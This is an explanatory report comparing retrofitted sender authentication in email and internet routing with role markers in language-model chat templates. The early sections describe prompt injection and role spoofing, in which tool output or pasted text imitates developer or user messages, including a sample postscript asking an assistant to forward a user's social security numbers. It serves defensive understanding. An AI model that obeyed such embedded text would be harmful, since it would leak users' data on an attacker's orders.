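# What retrofitting authentication onto legacy internet protocols predicts for chat templates

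## Sender claims without proof, on the internet and in chat prompts

In email, internet routing and telephone caller ID, whoever sends a message also states who sent it, and the original systems passed that claim on without checking it. Engineers added authentication decades later, when too many people relied on these systems for them to be replaced. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a similar weakness. A model receives a conversation as one long stream of text, which contains both words written by strangers and the short markers that name the speaker of each part. The three older systems show what happens when people try to add proof of identity to something already in use.

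Email is the clearest case. The sender's own software fills in the "From" line. Klensin (2008) conceded in *RFC 5321*, the specification of the protocol that carries mail between servers, that even "fairly casual users" can connect directly to a receiving server and compose mail that seems to come from somewhere else. A message has one sender address in the commands that the servers exchange (the envelope) and another in the header that the reader sees, and the protocol does not require them to match.

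The separately run networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach. The original protocol gives the neighbours no way to check these announcements, so a network can announce a block that belongs to someone else. On a telephone call, the caller's side supplies the number that appears on the screen, so a company that runs its own switchboard can set it to send whatever number it chooses. In a prompt, the claim about the sender is the marker that names a message's source.

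This openness had uses. Klensin called attempts to stop people from entering other people's addresses "largely misguided", because an assistant may send mail for an employer, or replies may need to go to a special mailbox. Chat systems also let one party write in another's name. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, allows developers to submit "assistant" messages that the model never produced, for example to begin a reply that the model then finishes. A scheme that adds proof therefore has to distinguish forgery from delegation, and the two can look the same to the recipient.

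### Identity, alteration and permission

"Trusting" a message can refer to three questions that security engineers treat separately: who sent it (authentication), whether it was altered on the way (integrity), and whether the sender is allowed to ask for what it requests (authorisation). A fraudster who registers a web domain one letter away from a bank's and signs every message correctly can pass the first two tests. The messages do come from that domain, unaltered, but this gives the fraudster no right to a customer's password.

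The question of who sent an email can have several answers. Klensin pointed out that authentication between mail servers generally identifies one server to the next, but verifies neither the chain of relays nor the person who sent the message. In his view, real security requires end-to-end methods, such as digital signatures on the message itself. Some changes made in transit are also harmless. Some servers add a missing date or message identifier, or complete an abbreviated address, for software too simple to do so itself. A strict integrity check cannot distinguish these repairs from tampering.

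The questions can have different answers in chat systems too. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summary. The pasted text ends with a postscript asking the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. The user is genuine and the text arrived exactly as sent, but the user probably never read the postscript. In another example, a user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on a company wiki page, which an attacker has changed. The user gave the page some authority, but it is no longer the page the user had in mind, and OpenAI says the assistant should stop and ask.

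### Adding proof to a system already in use

A retrofit is a security mechanism that engineers add to a protocol already in wide use, and it must keep working with parties that have not upgraded. The retrofits discussed here are meant to stop spoofing, in which a sender makes a message appear to come from someone else.

Retrofitted authentication requires work from both the claimed sender and the receiver. The claimed sender has to publish something others can check, either by signing messages or by posting a record. The receiver has to enforce the check by rejecting or downgrading messages that fail. Recording failures without acting on them, which a domain owner can request under the email standard DMARC, is not enforcement.

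Under partial deployment, some parties publish or enforce and others do neither. Suppose a share *p* of senders publish and, independently, a share *e* of receivers enforce. The retrofit then stops a forgery sent to a random receiver in a random sender's name with probability *p* × *e*. If half of senders publish and half of receivers enforce, three in four forgeries still get through. Attackers can do better by impersonating a sender who has not published.

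A message with no proof attached is hard to judge because it may be a forgery or may come from an honest sender who has not upgraded. A receiver that rejects all such messages will lose honest ones. Rejection becomes safe only when the claimed sender has made known that its genuine messages always carry proof, and when nothing along the way strips the proof off. Residual spoofing is impersonation that still works against parties that have deployed the retrofit correctly, and some of it survives even full deployment. The lookalike bank domain is an example.

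### From a conversation to a stream of tokens

A language model, including one trained for chat, takes in a sequence of tokens (numbered vocabulary entries for words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Chat models have no built-in handling of roles, the labels that identify where each message comes from, according to *Templates for Chat Models* by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them. Developers create the appearance of a conversation by formatting the text in a fixed way and training the model on text in that format.

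Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows the steps in a short conversation, which starts as a list of messages, each with a role field and a content field. The first message has the role "system" and contains an instruction to answer weather queries in the unit used at the location. The second has the role "user" and contains a request for the current temperature in Paris. Along with the list, the application passes a description of a tool, which is a function the model can request, in this case one that looks up temperatures. The model responds with a structured request to call the function with "Paris, France" and Celsius.

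The model cannot run the function, so the application runs it and adds two messages to the list: the model's request, under the role "assistant", and the result, the text "22", under the role "tool". The application then calls the model again with the longer list, and the model replies that it is 22°C in Paris. Both messages are needed because the model keeps no record of its own between calls. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* explains that the model has only the chat history to work from, so it could not interpret a result without the matching request.

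Up to this point the structure is sound, because role and content are separate fields and nothing written in the content can change the role.

The separation weakens at the next step, rendering. A chat template is the set of formatting rules that turns the list into one sequence. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* describes it as stored with the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens. In a common format, the template writes each message as an opening marker, the role name, the content and a closing marker. After the last message, it adds the opening of a new assistant message. Without that opening, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

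Formats differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two models built on Mistral-7B, one of which encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while the other puts a marker naming the speaker before each message. The tool role is the least settled. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that model families mark it with quite different tokens and that one family, Gemma-3, has no native tool role at all. In a rendered example for Qwen3 in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, the result of a multiplication appears inside a *user* message, with only a pair of tool-response tags around it. The result had a separate tool role in the original list of messages, but in the rendered string it has the same outer label as a person's words.

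Tokenization is the last step. The tokenizer splits ordinary text into pieces and converts each of the template's main markers into a reserved token (also called a special token or control token), a vocabulary entry that only the template should insert. If someone types a marker's characters into a message, the result depends on the software. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes commercial providers as sanitising such input, so that a typed marker may reach the model as several ordinary tokens instead of the reserved one.

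In the Paris conversation, the untrusted text is the "22" supplied by a weather service. It is harmless, but a tool message can contain any string. If the tool fetched web pages instead, the same message could hold thousands of words by an unknown author. After rendering, those words are in the same string as the developer's instructions and the user's request.

Engineers call this arrangement in-band signalling, which means that control information travels in the same channel as the content it controls. Nobody planned it as a security boundary. Ye and colleagues recount that around 2020 people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts because a model that had seen many written dialogues would then supply an answer. With ChatGPT, software began inserting the markers. The tool role was first used to return the results of simple functions, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks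 by using tools) now receive outside information through it.

### Roles as a source of authority

Roles now also determine whose instructions take priority. Under the instruction hierarchy, a model should prefer system instructions to the user's, and the user's to anything in tool output. OpenAI uses a more detailed version with five message roles. It reserves "system" for itself and gives application developers a separate role, whereas in the Paris example the developer writes the system message.

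| Role | Source of the text, per OpenAI | Default authority | How a stranger's words can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Above developer and user | The writer copies in outside material |
| Developer | The application's developer | Above user | Documents inserted into the instructions |
| User | The end user, or data supplied to the model | Below developer | Pasted text |
| Assistant | The model | None | The model repeats what it has read |
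| Tool | A program | None | Directly, as the program's output |

Certain root rules rank above all of these, and no message can override them. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. Quoted or untrusted text has no authority, even inside a user's message, unless someone with authority delegates some to it, as the user with the wiki page did.

These are rules of authorisation, so they apply once the sender is known. OpenAI specifies that the application, not the model, sets the role, which establishes the sender in the list of messages but doesn't determine how the model interprets the rendered sequence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target for behaviour that deliberately omits details such as token formats, because those may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. That is reasonable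 for a specification, but it means that ranking senders and identifying them are separate engineering tasks.

Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as low-privilege content taking over the authority of a more privileged role. That is closer to what this report calls role spoofing, which is prompt injection that works by making text appear to come from a more trusted role. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because an agent may carry out a web page's request simply because the request looks helpful, even if the page doesn't misrepresent who wrote it. Better proof of authorship would not obviously prevent that.

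Role spoofing can come from the user or from tool output, such as a web page. A user can imitate the system's instructions, or invent earlier assistant replies so that the model appears to have agreed already. Tool output can contain a made-up command from the user. The attacker may try to reproduce the reserved markers or may only write in the trusted speaker's style. Ye and colleagues set out to measure, inside the model, the effect of imitating that style.

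### Checking the claim, or making it impossible to write

One kind of remedy is cryptographic. The sender attaches a value that nobody could feasibly compute without a secret key. With a digital signature, the sender computes *s* = Sign(private key, message), and anyone with the matching public key can run Verify(public key, message, *s*), which returns accept or reject. With a keyed code, the sender and the checker share one secret key, and the checker recomputes the code and compares it with the one attached. Anyone who can check a keyed code can also produce one, so keyed codes suit the servers of a single company better than a network of strangers.

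With either method, changing the message makes the check fail, so a pass is evidence that the text came from the claimed sender and wasn't altered. The check covers only the data included in the computation. If a developer signs the words of a message but not its role, an attacker can move those words to a different role and the signature will still be valid. A pass also doesn't establish what the sender is permitted to do, as the fraudster with the lookalike domain shows.

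The other family is architectural, meaning that the designer gives content no way to express a role. A tokenizer can be built never to produce reserved tokens from text in a content field, so that markers come only from the template. A more thorough design supplies the role as a separate input alongside the tokens, where no text can alter it. Neither design needs keys or requires the weather service or the web page's author to do anything. But the protection covers only the system that one operator controls. If that operator's application puts a stranger's text in the user field by mistake, the system will label it as the user's.

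In a chat system, the first family depends on the second. Ordinary software checks a signature before the model runs, then must pass the result to the model, typically by placing the text under a role marker. A valid signature on the developer's message therefore doesn't, by itself, keep the model from being fooled by a web page later in the same sequence that convincingly imitates the developer.

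## Email: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Email has three authentication standards: the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) and Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC). For each, the owner of a domain publishes records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, and receiving mail servers look up those records. DMARC exists because a forger can pass both SPF and DKIM without controlling the domain that the reader sees.

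### One forged message

Suppose a criminal who owns crook.example wants to send an invoice that appears to come from accounts@bank.example. The criminal's server connects to the recipient's mail server, gives an envelope sender address, and then transmits the message, including its visible "From" line.

SPF applies to the envelope. The bank publishes a list of the network addresses from which its mail may come. The receiving server looks up the list for the envelope's domain and checks whether the connecting server's address is on it. If the criminal writes bank.example on the envelope, the check fails. So the criminal publishes an SPF record for crook.example that lists the criminal's own server, and writes crook.example on the envelope instead. SPF now passes, and the reader still sees the bank's name in the "From" line.

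With DKIM, the sending server digitally signs the body and a chosen set of header fields, then attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain. The receiver fetches that domain's public key from DNS and verifies the signature. But any domain can sign any message, so the criminal can attach a valid signature from crook.example. The criminal can also leave the message unsigned, since an unsigned message could come from an honest sender.

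DMARC ties both checks to the visible "From" domain. A message passes if at least one of these conditions holds:

- SPF passes, and the envelope domain aligns with the "From" domain.
- DKIM passes, and the signing domain aligns with the "From" domain.

Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Under relaxed alignment, they only need to belong to the same organisation's domain, so news.bank.example aligns with bank.example. Nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient, according to the current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026, RFC 9989). The forged invoice fails DMARC because its SPF and DKIM passes were both for crook.example.

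How a receiver treats mail that fails depends partly on the policy in the bank's DMARC record. With "none", the bank expresses no preference. With "quarantine", it tells receivers that failing mail is suspicious, and they typically put it in the spam folder. With "reject", it says that any failing message is an invalid use of its name. The bank can also ask receivers for regular reports on who is sending mail under its domain and whether that mail passed.

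The receiver makes the final decision about how to handle a message. Herr and Levine forbid receivers to reject a message solely because the domain owner's policy is "reject", and say that a policy of "none" must not change how a receiver handles mail. Enforcement therefore requires both a request from the owner and an action by the receiver, and surveys of public DNS records can count only the requests.

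A DMARC pass validates only the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign, so it can't distinguish the bank's chief executive from an intern. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of the security effects of email forwarding, observes that efforts to authenticate individual senders have long struggled because there is no effective way to bind people's identities to cryptographic keys at scale.

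The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published DMARC as an informational document in March 2015. It moved DMARC to the standards track only in May 2026, with RFC 9989. By then, more than half of the most popular domains already had a DMARC record.

### A genuine message on a mailing list

Suppose Bob sends an honest message to a gardening mailing list. His company owns example.com, lists its servers under SPF, signs its mail with DKIM and publishes a DMARC policy of "reject". The message passes every check when it reaches the list's server. The list software then adds "[Gardening]" to the subject, appends a footer with an unsubscribe link, and sends a copy to each subscriber, including Carol.

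Carol's provider receives the copy from the mailing list's server. If the list kept Bob's address on the envelope, SPF fails because his company hasn't authorized that server. If the list used its own address, SPF passes, but for the list's domain, which doesn't align with example.com. The list's footer changed the body and its tag changed the subject, so Bob's DKIM signature no longer verifies. The message therefore fails DMARC, as the forged invoice did.

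Simple forwarding does less damage. Herr and Levine describe a bank customer who gives the bank an alumni address that relays mail to a real mailbox. The relaying server isn't on the bank's SPF list, but it usually doesn't change the text, so the DKIM signature stays valid.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | Passes for crook.example | Passes for crook.example | Fails |
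| Bank's message, relayed by an alumni address | Fails | Passes for the bank | Passes |
| Bob's post, relayed by the list | Passes for the list, or fails | Fails | Fails |

If Carol's provider honours the "reject" policy, she never sees Bob's post. The list software gets a refusal, may mark her address as invalid, and can then unsubscribe her automatically. The policy that Bob's company chose therefore causes problems for Carol and the list.

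For this reason, Herr and Levine say that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "reject". They advise an owner who still wants to do so to spend at least a month at "none" and an equally long period at "quarantine", and to compare the results. They add that few receivers make allowances for relayed mail, that few organisations consider the effect on their users, and that it is "unlikely that any advice in this document will change that".

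List operators found their own way out by rewriting the "From" line. Some lists substitute the list's address, while others fold Bob's address into a longer one under the list's domain. The copy then passes DMARC because the domain it names really did send it. But Bob's own address has gone from the "From" line or survives only inside another one, so the list has had to change the very claim that DMARC was built to protect. (Telephone networks also lose signatures along the way, but mostly because older equipment can't carry them.)

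Mailing lists are one reason for an owner to stay at "none". Another is mail from outside firms, such as a newsletter company, that send on the owner's behalf but aren't set up to produce an aligned pass. The owner can find these senders in the reports, but Herr and Levine warn that it may take many months of reports to be sure of having found them all. At "none", the owner gets the reports and loses no mail.

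### Two repairs for forwarding

The obvious remedy is for the intermediary to add its own signature, as in the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF published as an experiment in 2019. Each intermediary records the authentication results it saw when the message arrived, and signs the record. The gardening list would record that Bob's message had passed DMARC on arrival, and Carol's provider could accept the copy on that basis.

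The criminal can also run a mail server and sign a false statement that the forged invoice had passed authentication, so Carol's provider has to know which intermediaries to believe. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that even early adopters settled for fixed lists of approved intermediaries, and that ten years of attempts produced no reputation system that worked across the internet. It summarizes the lesson in the heading "Signatures Are Not Trust". Another weakness of ARC was that an intermediary could record that the message had changed, but not what had changed.

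The IETF reopened its DMARC working group in April 2026 solely to retire ARC, with a November 2026 milestone for requesting approval. The group's charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*, concludes that ARC has had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". But in early 2026 a participant who signed as Seth wrote to the group's mailing list of evidence that ARC was strongly adopted, and wanted to leave its retirement to whatever standard replaced it. CaptainDNS's *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026), a vendor's article from June, describes ARC as still required in practice for some mail to Gmail and Apple's iCloud. These accounts can all be true if a few very large providers use ARC and most other operators ignore it.

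The proposed successor is DKIM2, described in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (2026) by Clayton of Yahoo, Chuang of Google and Gondwana of Fastmail. Under DKIM2, every system that forwards a message adds a signature, and a system that alters the message also attaches a "recipe" for undoing its changes. Carol's provider would use the gardening list's recipe to restore the old subject and pick out which lines of the body to keep. It would then check the signature from Bob's company against the rebuilt original.

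This improves on ARC because the provider no longer has to trust the list's account of what Bob wrote. It still has to judge what the list added. A malicious intermediary could insert a link to a fake login page, document the insertion correctly and sign everything. The design lets a receiver identify who made the change, so that the right domain is blamed and loses reputation. Some intermediaries can also declare that their changes are irreversible. Clayton and colleagues expect this mainly from services such as security gateways, which have a contract with the next recipient.

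DKIM2 is still some way from deployment. The draft dated 1 November 2026 was still a working-group document, and PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained*, another vendor's account, stated in August that no mailbox provider had deployed it. DKIM2 is also a retrofit, so a mailing list that hasn't upgraded will keep breaking signatures and won't leave a recipe for undoing its changes.

### How many domains ask for enforcement

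The most recent survey comes from Palisade, a company that sells email-authentication services. On 14 August 2026, it looked up the records of 99,300 domains from a list of the 100,000 most popular. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, by Palisade's chief executive, Chenard, reports that 58.1% of the domains publish DMARC. Of those, 64.0% have a policy of quarantining or rejecting mail that fails the check, which is about 37% of all the domains. Palisade has an interest in showing that much work remains, although anyone can look up the same public records.

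Länge, Ballreich and colleagues have no such interest. For *From Matrix to Metrics*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), they scanned the top 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4% in that time. They also applied a stricter test of protection. An owner can set a weaker policy for subdomains, and under the older specification could apply the policy to only a percentage of failing mail. Either choice can let forged mail through, so they counted a domain with "reject" for its main name and "none" for its subdomains as unprotected. They recommend "reject" for the main name and all subdomains, applied to all failing mail, with reports switched on. Only 13.1% of the domains had this configuration in April, and 14.8% in December.

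Länge and colleagues also cite a 2025 measurement by Kondo and colleagues, which found that about 50% of the top million domains used DMARC and under 20% used it effectively. Länge and colleagues complain at one point that "effective" was never defined, but elsewhere take it to mean a policy of quarantine or reject. Two further scans cover less popular domains. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* counts 458,467 domains with a DMARC record in the top million. *Email Authentication 2026*, a report by the vendor DMARCguard, covers 5.5 million domains.

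| Survey | Date | Domains | Publish DMARC | Ask for quarantine or reject (share of all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues | 1 April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 25.8% |
| Kondo and colleagues | 2025 | Top million | About 50% | Under 20% |
| DMARCguard | 27 February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% |
| Berezin | July 2026 | Top million | About 46% | About 22% |
| Chenard | 14 August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37.2% |

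The figures for similar sets of domains differ widely (25.8% and 37.2%), so any one row is only a rough guide. The KIT team's stricter test explains part of the gap, and sixteen months of growth may explain more. In all the surveys, many domains publish a record that requests no action, and adoption is lower among less popular domains.

DMARC enforcement declines with popularity even within the top 100,000 domains. Palisade found that 72.3% of the thousand most popular domains publish DMARC and that 83.4% of those request enforcement, or about 60% of all domains in that group. Among DMARC publishers ranked between 90,000 and 100,000, 57.4% request enforcement. The higher rate among popular domains helps ordinary email readers, since criminals often impersonate well-known companies, but smaller firms and their customers are left exposed.

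Even if every receiver refused failing mail when the domain owner asked, a forgery in the name of a randomly chosen popular domain would avoid refusal about 63% of the time, leaving aside spam filters, because 37% of those domains ask for refusal. In practice, receivers refuse less mail than owners ask them to. Blechschmidt and Stock, whom Länge and colleagues cite, found in 2023 that 37 of the 47 email providers they examined specified DMARC but that providers often did not enforce it.

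Owners also change their settings slowly. In the KIT data, 89% of domains kept the same configuration for all eight months. Of the 4,069 that moved from no DMARC record to a valid one, about 63% started with a policy of no action, and the owners of half of those requested no reports either. Without reports, an owner has little evidence that a stricter policy is safe. Chenard found that 20.7% of the publishers in Palisade's scan had no address for the regular reports.

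It is hard to tell from DNS records alone how much of this is due to mailing lists and false alarms. Länge and colleagues saw 185 domains go from no record to a "quarantine"-level policy and back to no record, and suspect that too much genuine mail had failed. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for a family, commented under Berezin's article that a "quarantine" policy might make delivery worse, and that there was no time to process the reports. But Berezin also found 58,064 domains with the same record, a bare "none" with no reporting address, and another 32,682 whose record differs only by a missing semicolon. Together they make up about a fifth of the domains in the top million that publish a DMARC record. Owners who had weighed the risk to mailing lists would have wanted the reports, so these records look more like they were copied to satisfy a checklist.

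### The bulk-sender mandates

The checklist came from the companies that run the largest mailbox services. They have unusual leverage. Berezin calculates that, among the top million domains that accept mail, Google and Microsoft receive it for 38.6%.

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced rules for bulk senders. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* defines a bulk sender as one that sends more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in one day. According to Länge and colleagues, Yahoo began requiring DMARC in February 2024, Google in June 2024 and Microsoft in May 2025. Bulk senders must use SPF and DKIM and publish a valid DMARC record with a policy of at least "none". Microsoft recommends "reject", while Google and Yahoo accept "none" as a starting point. All three recommend reports but don't require them.

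The provider may send mail that breaks the rules to the spam folder or refuse it. DMARCguard quotes a notice on Google's help pages that Gmail would step up enforcement from November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

A company that sends newsletters can meet all these requirements with a DMARC policy of "none". It must make its own mail authenticate properly, so receivers can recognise the genuine newsletters. But a "none" policy doesn't ask receivers to refuse mail forged in the company's name, and the mandates let the company decide whether to request that.

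The survey data fit this reading. Berezin finds a step increase in publication after the 2024 rules but none in enforcement, and the enforcing share of publishers fell by 0.44 percentage points in the thirty days before the July 2026 snapshot. That fall could have happened without anyone weakening a policy, since new publishers who start at "none" also lower the share. In the KIT study, more than a third of the 2,160 domains that moved into the recommended configuration came directly from "none" with reports, so the minimum does serve as a first step for some owners. Similar outside pressure has helped other retrofits spread, including web encryption.

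### Impersonation that passes the checks

Even when a domain owner publishes "reject" and a receiver honours it, a criminal can still impersonate the owner. Herr and Levine exclude two of the most common methods, lookalike domains and display names, from DMARC's scope. The display name is the free text beside the address in the "From" line. A criminal can write a bank's name there and use any address, which works on a recipient who reads only the name.

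A criminal who has stolen an employee's password can send mail through the company's own servers without forging anything. The servers sign it like any other message, and the company's DMARC policy doesn't stop it because the mail did come from the domain. DMARC Report, a vendor's blog, quotes an FBI figure of $3.05 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier, often to redirect a payment. The total doesn't show how much was lost to forgeries that DMARC could have stopped.

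Delegation opens a similar route. Some owners publish SPF lists so broad that they cover whole networks, and anyone who can send from one of those networks may get an aligned pass. Under relaxed alignment, a stranger who controls the DNS records of one subdomain of example.com can also send mail as example.com itself and pass. An owner can prevent this by choosing strict alignment, but few do. A retrofit that must keep old arrangements working tends to inherit their weaknesses. Clayton and colleagues, for example, keep the permissive default in DKIM2, calling it "unfortunate" but the only way to avoid considerable disruption to existing practice.

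In a replay attack, the attacker obtains one malicious message with a valid signature from a reputable domain, perhaps by opening an account there and writing to their own address. The attacker then sends copies to many people from other servers. DKIM doesn't cover the envelope, so the signature remains valid for every new recipient. SPF no longer gives an aligned pass, but DMARC needs only one of the two, so the mail still passes under the reputable domain's name. Replay also gets around any limit the signing domain may set on how much each customer can send. DKIM2 is meant to make replay harder by including the sender and recipient addresses of each hop in the signed data. A system that resends a message would have to sign as an intermediary, and a large provider could count copies that arrive through an unexpected third party.

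The last route exploits differences in how programs read the "From" line. On the receiving side, one program reads it to find the domain to check, and another reads it to show the recipient who sent the message. Addresses can contain comments, encoded text and other unusual forms, so the two programs can interpret the same address differently. *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (2020), a large-scale study of sender spoofing, demonstrated several such cases. In one group, certain characters made a program stop reading the address early. In another, the mail program decoded an encoded address and displayed a trusted sender, while the DMARC check ran on the attacker's own domain and passed. SPF, DKIM and DMARC all worked correctly in that group, but they checked a domain the recipient never saw. In a chat system, the application and the model are a comparable pair.

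A message that names several senders causes a related problem, because DMARC is designed for exactly one "From" domain. Herr and Levine warn that attackers can add a second domain to prevent the check from running while the mail program still displays the forged name. A receiver can refuse such messages, since most of them are abusive. It can also check each domain and apply the strictest policy among those that fail, but then it must limit the number of domains so that an attacker can't overload it with a long list. Under the DKIM2 draft, a "From" line with more than one address can never count as authentic.

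## Internet routing: signed records of who may announce an address block

Autonomous systems are the separately run networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). They belong to access providers, hosting companies, universities and others, and each has its own identifying number. Chen, Li and colleagues report that there were about 77,600 in March 2025 in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*.

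Hetzner, a German hosting company, is network 24940 and holds the address block 162.55.0.0/16. It announces the block to neighbouring networks. Each network that accepts the announcement adds its own number before passing it on, so the announcement carries a path listing the networks it has crossed. Traffic for the block follows this path back to the origin, Hetzner.

A block written /*n* contains 2^(32−*n*) addresses, so a /16 has 65,536 and a /24 has 256. When a router has routes to several blocks that contain the same address, it uses the smallest block, and compares things like path length only among routes to that block. This rule lets a network send part of its traffic through a different provider. It also lets anyone who announces a /24 inside Hetzner's /16 draw the traffic for those 256 addresses from every network that accepts the route, however long its path.

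This happened by accident in February 2008. Pakistan Telecom wanted to cut off access to YouTube within Pakistan, so it announced a smaller block inside YouTube's address space. Pakistan Telecom's provider passed the route on, and YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

### Route Origin Authorizations

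The retrofit is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which the regional registries that allocate addresses also issue certificates for them. The holder of a block can use its certificate to sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). A ROA contains the block, the number of the network that may announce it and, optionally, a maximum length for announcements of smaller blocks inside it. Without a maximum length, the ROA permits only the block itself.

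Other networks can download the ROAs and compare them with the announcements they receive, a practice known as route origin validation. There are three possible results:

- Valid: a ROA covers the announced block, the origin matches, and the block is no smaller than the maximum length allows.
- Invalid: at least one ROA covers the block, but none of them matches the announcement.
- Not found: no ROA covers the block.

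A validating network normally discards invalid routes and keeps the rest. Unlike a domain owner with a DMARC policy of "none", an address holder can't publish a ROA just to monitor its effects, because the ROA immediately makes every conflicting announcement invalid, including any from the holder itself. IPinfo found that the Italian operator WIND TRE was announcing 34 routes that its own ROAs didn't allow. None of them reached more than 77 of IPinfo's monitoring points, compared with about 617 for the signed blocks around them.

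Networks can't safely reject routes that have no ROA. The internet engineer Job Snijders argued in the comments under *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), an article from the Asia-Pacific registry APNIC, that networks should keep accepting such routes forever. If a registry's mistake made all the ROAs vanish, networks that required them couldn't reach anything. A co-author of the article suggested giving unsigned routes a lower priority, but Snijders replied that this would help little, since routers choose the more specific route regardless of priority.

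### Who signs and who checks

Publication of signed records has grown quickly. By IPinfo's count, the share of announced blocks that are valid rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% in September 2026. It had risen by only three or four percentage points in each of the two previous years. Much of the jump came from China, where the share of addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7% to 83.0% (counting only IPv4, the older address format). Outside China, that share rose by about five points, about as much as the year before.

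Far fewer networks check routes against these records. Networks don't have to disclose whether they validate, so researchers infer it from whether a network can reach addresses whose routes are invalid. Chen and colleagues combined three surveys from March 2025 and found that at least one survey identified 7,275 networks, or 9.4% of the total, as validating. LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did not validate at all and only 12.3% had full protection.

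Yet invalid routes don't spread far. IPinfo checked how many of the routers that feed two public archives of routing data could see each block. A typical valid block was visible to 596 routers, a typical block without a ROA to 595, and a typical invalid block to only two. This is probably because many of the largest carriers validate routes. When a large carrier discards a route, the smaller networks that depend on that carrier never receive it, even if they don't check routes themselves.

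### Hijacks that a protected network can't see

This kind of protection can fail when a validating network sends traffic through one that doesn't validate. Chen and colleagues, in a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, illustrate the problem with seven networks labelled A to G. E holds a block of addresses, and G falsely announces a smaller block inside it. A gets its routes from B, which validates. C and F don't validate.

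1. G's announcement travels through F and C to B, which discards it as invalid.
2. A therefore never receives it. A's routing table contains only the genuine route to E, which runs through B and C.
3. A sends traffic for the smaller block along that route.
4. C has accepted G's announcement, so it follows the more specific route and sends the traffic to G.

Nothing in A's routing table shows that anything is wrong. A would find out only if it traced where its packets actually go or if someone else noticed. Chen and colleagues call this stealthy hijacking.

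The researchers confirmed one case in February 2025. SEACOM, a carrier that validates announcements, had a genuine route to a /16 held by SingNet in Singapore and no route to one /24 inside it. But packets they traced from SEACOM to that /24 ended up at Innove Communications in the Philippines. The Italian carrier Sparkle, which lay on the genuine route, didn't validate and had accepted Innove's announcement of the /24. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025), by one of the researchers, calls the incident most likely a harmless misconfiguration. SingNet's operator is the main shareholder in Innove's parent company.

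To look for more cases, the team compared daily routing tables over two months. They searched for networks that saw only a valid route while another network along that route seemed to hold a conflicting, invalid one. They found 1,394 possible incidents and rated 318 of them high-confidence. Removing repeats from one day to the next reduced the 1,394 to 110, so the 318 must also include repeats. Of the 110, 67 showed signs of poor practice, such as leasing addresses without updating the registries. The other 43 had no such explanation, but that doesn't prove they were deliberate.

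The researchers then modelled the whole internet, assuming that networks prefer routes through paying customers and then the shortest path. For every combination of a victim whose traffic is at stake, a target that holds the addresses, and a hijacker, they worked out whether the hijacker would succeed by announcing a smaller block.

| Modelled result for a random attempt | No network validates | 7,275 networks validate |
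|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, and the victim receives the false route | 98.6% | 41.9% |
| Succeeds, and the victim doesn't receive it | 0% | 14.1% |
| Succeeds in total | 98.6% | 56.0% |

Chen and colleagues describe their headline figure, 14.1%, as a risk that arises solely from partial validation. That description is easy to misread, because they also state that each of these hijacks would have been possible with no validation. Removing the checks only lets the false route reach more networks. Validation made these hijacks harder to see, which matters because many detection systems work by watching routing tables, but the total success rate fell by more than 40 percentage points.

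The 56% is hard to reconcile with IPinfo's finding that almost nobody sees a typical invalid route. The two measurements are eighteen months apart, and the public archives draw heavily on large networks, which are more likely to validate than the average network in the model. The model flagged 95.9% of the team's high-confidence incidents as possible, but that test contained no negative cases, so it couldn't measure how often the model flags hijacks that would fail.

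Chen and colleagues expect stealthy hijacks to decline as more networks validate, and to almost disappear once adoption passes 40%. Until then, B could protect A by discarding both the false route and all traffic for the smaller block. When a reader suggested this in a comment on the 2025 article, Yihao Chen replied that operators generally consider it too aggressive and that attackers could abuse it to cause outages. If networks did this, anyone able to announce a false route could cut off the addresses it covers.

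### The Virtualizor hijack

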